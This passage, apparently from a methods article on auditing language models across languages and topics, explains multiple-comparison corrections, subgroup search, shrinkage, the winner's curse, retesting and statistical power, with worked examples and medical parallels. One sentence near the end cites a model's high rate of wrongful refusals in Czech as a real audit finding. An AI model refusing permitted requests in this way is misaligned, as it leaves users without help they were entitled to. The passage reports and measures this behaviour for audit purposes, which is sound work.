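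An auditor who compares each language with the average of all seven falls outside these results. Gaps from a shared average add up to zero, so a high estimate for one language pushes the others down, and the correlations are negative. For such cases Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a version that holds under any dependence. It replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For 112 cells the sum is 5.3, so dividing by it lowers a 10% level to 1.9%. In the invented audit, this would cut the flags from about nine to about seven. Most audits probably don't need this much caution. When Cherian and Candès estimated the average from the same data in tests on census records, the rate of false flags stayed well below the nominal 10%, partly because few groups were exactly at the average.

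A better approach is to measure the dependence and use it. The bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by redrawing from the data at hand, can do this:

1. Compute the gap ε̂(G) and its standard error s(G) for every cell G.
2. Draw a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt together with all its translations, and recompute every gap as ε*(G).
3. Record the largest value of (ε*(G) − ε̂(G))/s(G) across all cells.
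4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, t*.
5. Flag every cell for which ε̂(G) > t* × s(G).

In large samples, this holds the familywise error rate to about 5%. With 112 independent cells, t* is about 3.3, almost the same as the Bonferroni threshold. If the seven languages always fail together, t* falls to about 2.7. A cell then needs a gap of 2.1 points instead of 2.5 to reach the threshold, and the chance of detecting a 2-point gap rises from 29% to 47%.

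Cherian and Candès developed their version mainly to certify groups as within tolerance. They multiply each group's deviation by its share of the data, because the estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise determine the maximum. The method can still exceed its nominal error rate in small samples. In one of their simulations, with a nominal rate of 10%, the actual rate was between 14.5% and 17% with 100 to 400 observations, and fell to 9.5% only with 1,600. Rare failures add to the problem, because resampling a cell with no failures never produces any variation.

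### Choosing the family

Every correction depends on which comparisons the auditor counts as one family. For example, a Bonferroni correction at 5% flags a Hindi cell with a p-value of 0.002 if the family is the 16 Hindi cells, where the cutoff is 0.0031, but not if the family is all 112 cells. Correcting within each language limits the chance of a false flag to 5% per language, but the chance of at least one false flag in the whole audit can still reach about 30%.

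The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less predictable, because its cutoff depends on the other p-values in the family. Suppose the Hindi cell has the only small p-value in the audit. At a 10% level, the procedure flags it among 16 cells, where the cutoff is 0.006, but not among 112, where the cutoff is 0.0009. If the model also does badly in other languages, and nine of those cells have even smaller p-values, the Hindi cell ranks tenth of 112, its cutoff rises to 0.009, and the procedure flags it.

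When an audit is split into families of comparisons, controlling the false discovery rate at q in each family also controls it at q overall, in a Bayesian sense, according to *Simultaneous inference* (2008). Benjamini and Yekutieli say much the same, but only for families that are large and contain some real effects.

That condition matters for *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the study of model-written explanations that reports only significant results. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% within small batches. For the basic comparison between two social groups, each combination of dataset, model, protected trait and metric type (yes-or-no or continuous) is a separate batch. The four datasets have 11 protected traits in total, so with five models and two metric types there are up to 110 batches. Across all five kinds of comparison in the study, there could be as many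 as 880, although comparisons with too little data were skipped.

The 5% limit applies to each batch separately, not to the 59 findings together. If none of the 110 batches contained a real disparity, up to 5.5 of them would still yield a false finding on average. Some behaviours are also counted as more than one finding. For example, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white law-school applicants included a note that gender and race had played no role, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. This difference appears as three findings: mentions of gender, mentions of race and the share of protected traits mentioned.

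The clearest results would probably remain significant after correction for a much larger family of comparisons. When the researchers changed a student's health label from good to bad, the share of GPT-4o mini's explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The results nearest the cutoff are less secure. The researchers give no clear mechanism for 6 of the 19 disparities in accuracy, and two of those six have corrected p-values above 0.04.

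A sensible family is the set of comparisons from which the auditor will pick the flags that readers see together. If a separate team decides on the release in each language, using only that language's results, each language can be its own family. If one summary lists the worst cells in the whole audit, the family is all 112 comparisons.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

When software searches combinations of attributes for problems, the number of comparisons grows beyond what an auditor could list. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, count every way of choosing one or more values of each attribute as a subgroup, so an attribute with v values contributes a factor of 2ᵛ − 1. Seven languages, 16 topics and four age bands give 127 × 65,535 × 15, or about 125 million subgroups. A Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value below 4 in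 10 billion.

One solution is to correct during the search. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which does this while looking for slices of data with high error. It starts with slices defined by one feature, such as country. It tests only those with a large enough effect size, starting with the largest slices, and then adds another feature to every slice it has not reported, including those it skipped.

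Slice Finder limits false discoveries with α-investing. This method starts with an error budget, draws on it for each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant result, so the number of tests doesn't have to be known in advance. Slice Finder uses its whole remaining budget on every test, assuming that most real problems turn up early. The order of the tests therefore matters, because a test that finds nothing can leave little or no budget for detecting a real gap later.

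Chung and colleagues state the guarantee as E[V]/E[R] ≤ α, where V is the number of false flags and R is the total number of flags. Benjamini and Hochberg had already shown that no procedure can achieve exactly this, because if the model has no real gaps, every flag is false and the ratio is 1. Adding a constant to the denominator solves the problem, but they called that remedy "somewhat artificial".

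The effect-size filter is a bigger practical concern, because it uses the same data as the tests. If 50 of 1,000 harmless slices look bad by chance, only those 50 reach the testing stage, and the correction accounts for 50 tests instead of 1,000. Searches also tend to favour tiny groups. In an experiment on census data from 30,000 people, which assumed that slices were statistically significant, the top five slices from one version of Slice Finder included groups of seven and five people. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later tool, has a minimum slice size as well as a p-value threshold.

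Scan statistics offer a different solution. The software finds the most unusual subgroup and then works out how unusual the best find would be if there were no real gaps. Menghani and colleagues build on a method called Bias Scan. When every prompt has the same expected failure rate θ, its score for a subgroup S with k failures in n prompts is

F(S) = max over q > 1 of [k log q − n log(1 − θ + qθ)]

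where q is the factor by which the odds of failure are higher in S. For 25 failures in 500 prompts and a reference of 3%, the score is 2.9. The search chooses the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, moves to the next attribute, and continues until the score stops rising. It repeats this from several random starting points, because any one run may end at a subgroup that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

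A score of 2.9 is impossible to interpret without knowing how widely the software searched. The auditor can account for the search by randomization. In the simplest version, the auditor shuffles the failures among the prompts, which removes any real link with subgroups, then reruns the whole search and records the top score. If fewer than 50 of 1,000 shuffled datasets produce a score as high as the real one, the finding is significant at the 5% level. This test accounts for all 125 million possibilities without listing them.

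If the shuffle separates translations of the same prompt, the result will look more significant than it is. A significant score is also better evidence that some subgroup differs than that the software has found that subgroup's exact boundaries. For very large collections of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest holding back some of the data, as FairTest does, and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to it. The auditor then needs to correct only for a short list of candidates.

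### The case against correcting

Some researchers think nobody should make these corrections. The best-known statement of this view is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) by Rothman, who was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology* and wrote a widely used textbook. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) describes his objection to adjustment as the clearest.

Rothman's practical argument is that reducing false positives increases false negatives. In the invented audit, for example, Bonferroni misses about four more real gaps than no correction does. He also argued that routine adjustment assumes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical research presumes that nature follows regular laws.

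*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests somebody ran. The interpretation of the Hindi cell, with a p-value of 0.002, did depend on that. The paper recommends describing which tests the researchers performed and why. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, call the concern about multiple comparisons unwarranted. In a later exchange, *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (1998), they say that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests and should not base them on p-values, which would leave little to adjust.

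Some of this criticism misdescribes the corrections. Critics had compared using Bonferroni to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and learning only that some are abnormal. Frane replies that this comparison fits a single overall test. Bonferroni limits false flags no matter which cells have real gaps, so it supports a statement about each cell and does not assume that chance explains everything. It does reduce power, which was one of Benjamini and Hochberg's reasons for proposing a less strict error rate.

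Rothman's advice not to correct suits an audit that publishes every cell, because readers who have all 112 estimates and their intervals can see that a few would look high by chance. The advice works badly for a report that lists only flagged cells, because the auditor has already selected the extreme results and readers can't see the rest. As a compromise, an auditor can leave the published rates and intervals uncorrected and use a correction only to decide which cells to highlight.

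### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also reject the usual corrections, but they do offer a replacement. They doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero, so they would find the invented audit's 100 cells at precisely 3% unrealistic. They worry more about claims that get the direction of a difference wrong, or badly misjudge its size. (They also write that Bonferroni implicitly assumes independent tests, which is a mistake.)

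Their alternative is a multilevel model, which treats the true rates of all the cells as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together. In the simplest case the estimate for cell j is

θ̂ⱼ = (yⱼ/sⱼ² + μ/τ²) / (1/sⱼ² + 1/τ²)

where yⱼ is the cell's observed failure rate, sⱼ its standard error, μ the average true rate across cells and τ the standard deviation of the true rates. The model estimates μ and τ from the data. The result is a weighted average of the cell's own rate and the overall rate, and a noisier cell moves further towards the overall rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling.

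Shrinkage makes false alarms rarer because it reduces the gaps between cells by more than it reduces their uncertainty. For two cells with the same standard error s, it multiplies the z-score of their difference by

1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

If the cells are truly alike, τ is small and almost no difference remains significant. The estimates barely change when the cells differ a lot, because τ is then large. Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, which do differ, and identified more differences with confidence using their model than using a false-discovery-rate correction.

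They also simulated an experiment on exam coaching in eight schools, with small true differences between schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. The conditions favoured the multilevel model, because the simulated effects came from the same bell-shaped distribution that it assumes.

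In a safety audit, the group that matters most may not fit that distribution. In the invented audit, μ is 3.3% and τ is 1.0 percentage point. Suppose one of the cells with a true failure rate of 8% had only 50 prompts. Its standard error, calculated from the average rate, would be about 2.5 points, and the model would give the cell's own data a weight of only 14%. The cell's estimate would average 4.0%, which is close to μ. The model would in effect treat a small group as similar to the others because there is too little data to show otherwise, and auditors often have the most reason to worry about small groups.

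The auditor can reduce this risk by adding information about the cells to the statistical model. For example, if the model includes the amount of training text in each language, the estimate for Kiswahili moves towards the rate for languages with similar amounts of text instead of the overall average. The auditor can also use a distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few extreme cells. Publishing the raw rate next to the shrunken one lets readers see how far the statistical model moved it.

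A multilevel model does not automatically protect every comparison in a study. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, makes no separate correction for multiple comparisons, partly because its models include random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. These random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but the differences between groups shrink only if the model also pools the group effects.

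Running more prompts is the most reliable way to protect a small group. With 500 prompts, the estimate for the cell with a true failure rate of 8% would average 6.3%, and with 2,000 it would average 7.4%.

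## How far the reported gaps are exaggerated

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes false flags, but it doesn't make the remaining figures accurate. A cell passes the threshold partly because its true failure rate is high and partly because the auditor happened to draw prompts on which the model did badly, so the published gap includes both effects. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

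### Deriving the winner's curse

In the invented audit, the Bonferroni correction flags a 5% cell only when its estimated gap is at least 2.53 percentage points. The true gap is 2 points, so every flagged estimate overstates it. The average overstatement can be calculated from the normal distribution.

Let ε be the true gap, s its standard error and t the threshold. The estimated gap is ε + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the cell passes when Z is at least

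a = (t − ε)/s

Write φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ(a) for the area under it to the left of a. The average of Z over the values that pass is the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards, divided by 1 − Φ(a). Because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), that integral is simply φ(a). The average gap among flagged estimates is therefore

E[ε̂ | ε̂ ≥ t] = ε + s × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

which is the mean of a truncated normal distribution. For the 5% cell, s is 0.975 points, a is 0.548, φ(a) is 0.343 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.292. The last term comes to 1.147 points. When such a cell raises a flag, it shows a failure rate of about 6.1% on average, and the auditor reports a gap of about 3.1 points instead of 2.

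The test's power is 1 − Φ(a), and the exaggeration grows as power falls. The next table keeps the true gap at 2 points and the Bonferroni threshold at its value for 112 tests, and varies only the number of prompts in each cell.

| Prompts per cell | Power | Average reported gap | Reported gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 13% | 4.3 points | 2.1 |
| 500 | 29% | 3.1 points | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 2.4 points | 1.2 |
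| 2,000 | 93% | 2.1 points | 1.03 |

These figures use the normal approximation. With exact binomial tests and 500 prompts, the 5% cell passes 18% of the time, and its average rate when it passes is 6.5%.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call overestimating the size of an effect a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a statistically significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%.

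The main example in "Beyond Power Calculations" (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, so only an observed difference of at least 6.5 points could have been significant. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under 1 point, which the survey was far too small to detect reliably. If the true difference were a full point, a significant estimate would be 8 times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. On average, it would be 25 times too large if the true difference were 0.3 points, and 77 times too large if it were 0.1 points.

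The first row of the table shows why a gap that survives a Bonferroni correction in a 250-prompt cell may be half as large as it looks. Somebody who sees such a gap may instead conclude that the problem is especially serious, because people often assume that an effect must be strong to reach significance in a small, noisy sample. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses this assumption as the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

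### Stricter thresholds exaggerate more

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration always falls as the true effect grows relative to its standard error, and always rises as the threshold gets stricter. Earlier work had shown the link with power only by simulation. They point to corrections for multiple comparisons as a common cause of low power.

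The table shows the effect in the invented audit under the same three rules as before, with 500 prompts per cell. For Benjamini-Hochberg, it uses the cutoff for nine flagged cells.

| Rule | Average reported gap, true gap 2 points | Average reported gap, true gap 5 points | Average reported gap, no true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
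| Bonferroni at 5% | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The 5-point gaps are reported at close to their true size because they pass the significance threshold nearly every time. The 2-point gaps are exaggerated more as the threshold gets stricter, so an auditor who moves from no correction to Bonferroni will list fewer cells that have no real gap but will overstate the modest gaps by more.

Exaggeration also distorts which gaps a developer fixes first. A true gap of 2 points in a 250-prompt cell appears as 4.3 points on average. It would rank above a true gap of 3.5 points in a 2,000-prompt cell, which appears at about its real size.

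### The same effect on AI leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse directly in *SOTA or Luck?*, using 14 language-model benchmarks that included tests of coding, customer service and instruction following. They studied selection of the best result, whereas an audit selects the worst. They split each benchmark's tasks randomly in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Ranking on half the tasks makes the bias about √2 times as large, so the equivalent for the full benchmarks is about 1.7 points.

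Scores near the bottom of a leaderboard tend to be too low, and scores near the top too high, because chance helped put them there. The language that comes last in a safety audit therefore probably scored low partly by chance. Its rank is also uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the two models tied for first could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 of the 173 entries were too close to separate from the lead. Before naming Hindi as a model's worst language, an auditor needs to check whether other languages could just as plausibly be last.

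Xu and colleagues calculate that when contenders have equal true scores, halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many tasks. The same holds for false flags in the audit, where quadrupling the prompts would cut the average reported gap under Bonferroni from 2.7 to about 1.4 points. Extra prompts help more in cells with a real gap, because they also raise the power to detect it. Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts reduces the exaggeration of a 2-point gap from 1.1 points to less than 0.1.

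### Confirming flags on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to run new prompts in each flagged cell and report the new rate. Auditors choose the cells using only the first batch, so the new rate equals the true rate on average. For the 5% cell, the expected gap falls from 3.1 points to the true 2. Retesting six flagged cells with 500 prompts each takes 3,000 prompts, about 5% of the original 56,000.

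The auditor has to report the new rate on its own, because averaging the two batches keeps half of the exaggeration and gives a reported gap of about 2.6 points. If the auditor publishes only the retests in which the cell is again significant at the 5% level, about 22% of the true 2-point gaps go unreported, and the rest show an average gap of 2.4 points. Publishing every retest avoids both the omissions and this remaining exaggeration.

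An auditor who uses the exaggerated gap to decide the size of the retest will include too few prompts. Detecting a 3.1-point gap 90% of the time with a one-sided 5% test takes about 360 prompts. If the true gap is 2 points, 360 prompts will detect it only about two-thirds of the time, and the auditor needs about 780 to detect it 90% of the time. Gelman and Carlin advise basing such calculations on evidence from outside the data. An auditor can instead use the tolerance, making the retest large enough to detect the smallest gap they have decided not to accept.

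The retest needs new prompts from the same source. Rerunning the old prompts only averages out the randomness in the model's answers, so a cell whose prompts happened to be unusually hard will look just as bad the second time. An AI judge that wrongly marks safe Japanese answers as unsafe will make the same mistake on new prompts, so the retest also needs human grading or at least a human check of the judge.

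A developer who changes the model between the two batches may also mistake a chance drop in the rate for an improvement. If the first batch gave 6.1% and the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will fall by 1.1 percentage points on average even if the change did nothing. To measure the effect of the change, the developer has to run the old and new versions of the model on the same fresh prompts.

### Splitting the data already collected

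When new prompts are unavailable, the auditor can use half of each cell's prompts to flag gaps and the other half to measure them. This removes the winner's curse but greatly reduces power. With 250 prompts per cell for the search, the Bonferroni test detects a 2-point gap 13% of the time instead of 29%, and a 5-point gap 80% of the time instead of 98%. The standard error for the 5% cell also rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. In most audits, running 3,000 extra prompts would be better than losing this much power and precision.

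Repeated splitting wastes less data than a single split. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted it to prompt tuning, where developers try many instructions on a benchmark and then report a score for the best. Their method repeatedly divides a separate set of test items, using one part to weight the candidates and another to score the result, and then averages the scores. The average describes the selection procedure rather than any one candidate. An auditor who used repeated splits this way would learn how bad the worst-looking cell typically is, but would still lack an unbiased rate for a particular cell, such as Hindi prompts about self-harm.

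Xu and colleagues correct the leaderboard without setting any data aside. They draw many samples smaller than the full benchmark (268 tasks out of 500, for example), pick the leader in each, and compare its score on that sample with its score on all the tasks. The average difference, rescaled to account for the smaller samples, estimates the inflation. In their split-half test, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It applies to a position on the list, not to a particular model, and it can overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise. For an auditor with no budget for a retest, it is still better than publishing the raw figure for the worst cell.

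All of this assumes that the second half consists of real graded answers. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decision rules evaluated with predictions from a statistical model. Such evaluations showed gains of around 60% when the true effect was zero, and sample splitting did not solve the problem. An auditor should therefore not confirm a flag with failures that a classifier predicts from earlier grades.

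### Intervals that allow for selection

The 95% coverage of an ordinary confidence interval applies across all repeated samples, not just those that produce a flag. Van Zwet and Cator proved that if power is below 50%, the intervals around significant estimates contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For the 5% cell in the invented audit, taking the standard error as known, 91% of the intervals around Bonferroni-flagged estimates contain the true rate. For a cell with no gap, none do, because any estimate high enough to be flagged has an interval that excludes the true rate of 3%.

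Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a remedy in 2005. They defined the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values, and showed how to control it by widening the intervals. If the auditor reports R intervals out of m and accepts an error rate α, each interval gets the confidence level

1 − Rα/m

With 6 flags among 112 tests and α = 0.05, the level is 1 − 6 × 0.05/112, or 99.73%. At that level, only about 0.3 of the 112 intervals would miss the truth on average. Even if every miss fell among the six flagged cells, that would be 0.3 out of 6, or 5%. (The full proof also has to allow for the number of flags varying from one audit to the next.)

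The adjusted intervals extend 3.0 standard errors to either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Suppose a flagged cell has 32 failures in 500 prompts, a rate of 6.4%. The ordinary interval runs from 4.3% to 8.5% and the adjusted one from 3.1% to 9.7%. The auditor can still say that the cell is worse than the 3% reference, but can say very little about how much worse it is.

The adjusted intervals are wider because the auditor reports only some of the cells. If the auditor publishes all 112 intervals, R equals m and the formula gives ordinary 95% intervals. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) makes the general point that adjusted intervals are narrowest when the researcher reports everything, and that uncorrected intervals are then enough to control the false coverage rate.

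Even when every result is published, a reader who looks only at the top of the table can still be misled, because the 95% coverage is an average over all the cells and the misses are concentrated among the most extreme estimates. According to *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017), the adjusted intervals also cover the highest-ranked values too rarely, and they cover the moderately ranked ones too often. They are still centred on the exaggerated estimate, which readers will naturally take as the best guess.

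Statisticians have since improved on the 2005 method. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, notes that the original intervals are wider than necessary. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, consider estimates selected for passing a threshold in one direction, which is how most flags work. Their interval extends about as far as the 2005 interval on the side facing the threshold, and about as far as an ordinary interval on the other side. For the cell with 32 failures, that gives roughly 3.1% to 8.5%. The midpoint is 5.8%, which is lower than the original estimate, as it should be. Shrinkage from a multilevel model also lowers the estimate, but it carries risks for small groups.

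A retest gives more information than any of these adjustments. With 500 fresh prompts, its interval is about 4 points wide and is centred on the true rate on average, whereas the 2005 interval is more than 6 points wide and centred too high.

### Selective reporting in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on how selective reporting changes a body of results, because drug companies must register their trials with the FDA and submit the data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the medical journals for each trial.

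The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 3 were published as not positive, and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. In each of these 11, the main outcome named in the protocol was not significant, and the article highlighted a different one that was. Nine of the articles left out the planned outcome. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's judgment.

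The drugs also appeared more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. When the researchers used FDA data for only the published trials, the average was 0.37, so missing trials explain only part of the increase. The rest came from how the journal articles presented the trials they did include.

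Claims about subgroups have an even worse record. A 2017 survey examined 64 randomised trials whose abstracts made 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group of patients. Only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test, which checks directly whether the effect differs between groups. Of those 46, the researchers had planned 13 in advance and had adjusted one for multiple testing. Researchers later tried to corroborate only five, using new trials or meta-analyses, and none of the five attempts found a significant subgroup difference. Five is a small sample, and a later trial can miss a real difference, but neither limitation affects the 71 claims that lacked a significant interaction test in the first place.

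The interaction test matters for audits too, because a flagged Hindi cell and the matching unflagged Korean cell may differ by a single failure. To claim that the model has a problem in Hindi but not in Korean, an audit has to test the difference between the two cells.

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) describes ISIS-2, which enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo, a 23% reduction in the odds of death. In a subgroup analysis that became famous in medicine, the investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign as a deliberate joke. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra, with 150 deaths against 147 on placebo, but reduced the odds of death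 by 28% for everyone else. EBCTCG, a collaboration of breast cancer trialists, labels the Gemini and Libra result a false negative in one of its tables.

Chance could easily produce this. Even if aspirin worked equally well for all 12 signs, the results would vary a good deal between them, because each sign had only about 150 deaths. By a rough calculation, the two least favourable signs combined would on average show almost no benefit. Two other subgroup findings in the trial were about as striking and sounded more plausible than the astrological one. Aspirin seemed not to save lives among diabetics or among patients who had already had a heart attack. The investigators doubted both results. Another trial had suggested that aspirin did help diabetics, and in ISIS-2 aspirin clearly reduced new heart attacks among patients with an earlier one (38 of 1,454 against 66 of 1,483).

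Auditors can find a plausible explanation for a result in any language or topic, so they don't get the warning that a silly subgroup gives that a result may be due to chance. They can attribute a poor result in Kiswahili to the model having had little training text in the language, and a good one to the developer having worked on it.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Unfavorable drug trials went unpublished, whereas an audit tool keeps only the results that make a model look bad. The winner's curse exaggerates the selected results in both cases, and the same truncated normal formula applies because it doesn't depend on why they were selected. The published trials made antidepressants look more effective than they were, which could lead doctors to overprescribe them. An alarm list instead makes the model look worse than it is in the flagged cells, which is usually the less dangerous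 error for a safety decision.

This reassurance is limited because the filter that exaggerates flagged gaps also understates unflagged ones. Under Bonferroni, unflagged cells with a 5% true rate show an average gap of 1.5 points instead of 2, so a developer who looks them up will underestimate the problems. The direction of the bias also depends on who selects the results. A developer choosing which of its own audit results to mention has much the same incentive as a drug company, which makes the antidepressant trials a close parallel in that case.

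Automated tools leave less room for the outcome switching that Turner and colleagues found, because they apply one threshold to every cell. It can still happen when a person chooses the metric or the reference rate after seeing the results. The FDA could recognise a switched outcome because it had the protocol, and an auditor's written plan makes the same check possible.

ISIS-2 is a weaker guide to how far a subgroup's own data can be trusted. It argued that a drug that helps patients overall probably helps most kinds of patient, so the overall result is often better evidence about a subgroup than the subgroup's own figures. Language models behave less uniformly across subgroups. For example, it would have been a mistake to dismiss Olmo's high rate of wrongful refusals in Czech as a chance result like the one for Libra patients in ISIS-2. An odd result in one language deserves a retest before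 anyone replaces it with the average.

Ease of retesting is also the greatest advantage audits have over clinical trials. Researchers could not repeat a trial of 17,187 heart patients to check the results for two star signs, and most of the subgroup findings in the 2017 survey were never retested. An auditor can retest all six flagged cells, often within days. Retesting mainly takes people's time, since native speakers may have to write the new Kiswahili prompts and human graders may have to read the answers. Some retests will be impractical for that reason, or because the developer has already withdrawn the model. In those cases the auditor should publish the adjusted interval and state that the gap was estimated from the same data used to flag it.

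Keeping the complete results is the easiest precaution. Turner and colleagues could measure the 32% inflation only because the FDA had files on the unpublished trials. If an auditor saves only the flagged cells, nobody can later work out how much the selection changed the reported gaps.

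## Deciding what an unflagged group means

Suppose two cells are unflagged, so a report that lists only flagged cells omits both. In one, the model failed on 15 of 500 prompts, exactly the 3% reference rate. In the other, it failed on 2 of 50. The first result makes a true failure rate much above 4.6% implausible, while the second is compatible with almost any rate up to 12%.

### How many prompts it takes to find a gap

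An auditor can work out in advance how large a gap an audit is able to detect. To compare two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. Here a is the number of standard errors that the test requires for significance, and b depends on the power the auditor wants (0.84 for 80%). For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a is 1.96, and telling 6% from 3% takes about 750 prompts per group. A Bonferroni correction for 112 tests raises a to 3.51 and the requirement to about 1,800.

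The invented audit needs fewer prompts because its auditor knows the reference rate exactly and tests only for harmful gaps. Detecting a cell with a 6% failure rate, double the reference rate, takes about 260 prompts without a correction and about 650 with Bonferroni. With 500 prompts per cell, the audit can therefore reliably detect the doubling without a correction but not with Bonferroni.

A group can show no failures in testing and still have a meaningful failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 3% failure rate, that chance is 4.8% for 100 prompts, so 100 prompts without a failure only just rule out a 3% rate at the 5% significance level. The upper 95% confidence limit after no failures is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the limits have to hold for all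 112 cells at once, 100 prompts without a failure rule out only rates above 7.4%.

### A study with nothing to flag

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, studied how well language models stand in for human annotators from different demographic groups. In a supplementary analysis, they had the open model gpt-oss-120b label texts for irony, sarcasm or hate speech, and counted how often its label disagreed with that of an individual person. They then tested whether this error rate depended on the person's age, ethnicity or other traits. None of the 21 tests they count was significant after a Bonferroni correction. (Their table actually lists 24, but the smallest p-value is 0.031, so the discrepancy doesn't matter.)

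These are the error rates by ethnicity on the sarcasm dataset, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The intervals come from the standard formula.

| Evaluators | Annotations | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 746 | 28% | 25% to 31% |
| Black | 117 | 38% | 29% to 47% |
| Asian | 70 | 30% | 19% to 41% |
| Mixed ethnicity | 43 | 23% | 10% to 36% |

The test for a difference among the four groups gave p = 0.161, which is not significant even before correction, but the study was too small to tell whether the model labels sarcasm equally well for everyone. If the true rates were 38% for Black evaluators and 28% for White ones, a direct comparison of groups this size would reach significance about 55% of the time, or 17% after correcting for 21 tests. A report that listed only flagged results would have omitted this test, and readers would probably have concluded that the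 model works equally well for all four groups.

Mehrotra and colleagues published the whole table and acted on the gap. Their method assigns more of a limited human annotation budget to groups that the model seems to label badly. It gave Black evaluators an average of 31.7 of 200 annotations, compared with 22.9 under random sampling. The average error in the estimates for that group was 8.2 points instead of 8.7, a small gain over 20 trials.

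They were less careful with the irony and hate speech datasets, where they concluded that the model's error does not differ across groups. With one type of prompt, its error on the irony dataset ranged from 25% to 38% across nationalities (p = 0.031). That is stronger evidence of a difference than the ethnicity gap on the sarcasm dataset, which Mehrotra and colleagues thought worth pursuing.

### The failures outside the flags

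In the invented audit, we can count the excess failures that a flag-only report leaves out. On average, each of the eight cells with a true rate of 5% produces 10 more failures than it would at the reference rate, and each of the four cells at 8% produces 25 more, for a total of 180 excess failures. The table shows how many of these occur in cells that the auditor, using the same normal tests as before, doesn't flag.

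| Rule | Excess failures in unflagged cells | Share of all 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 18 | 10% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 35 | 20% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 59 | 33% |

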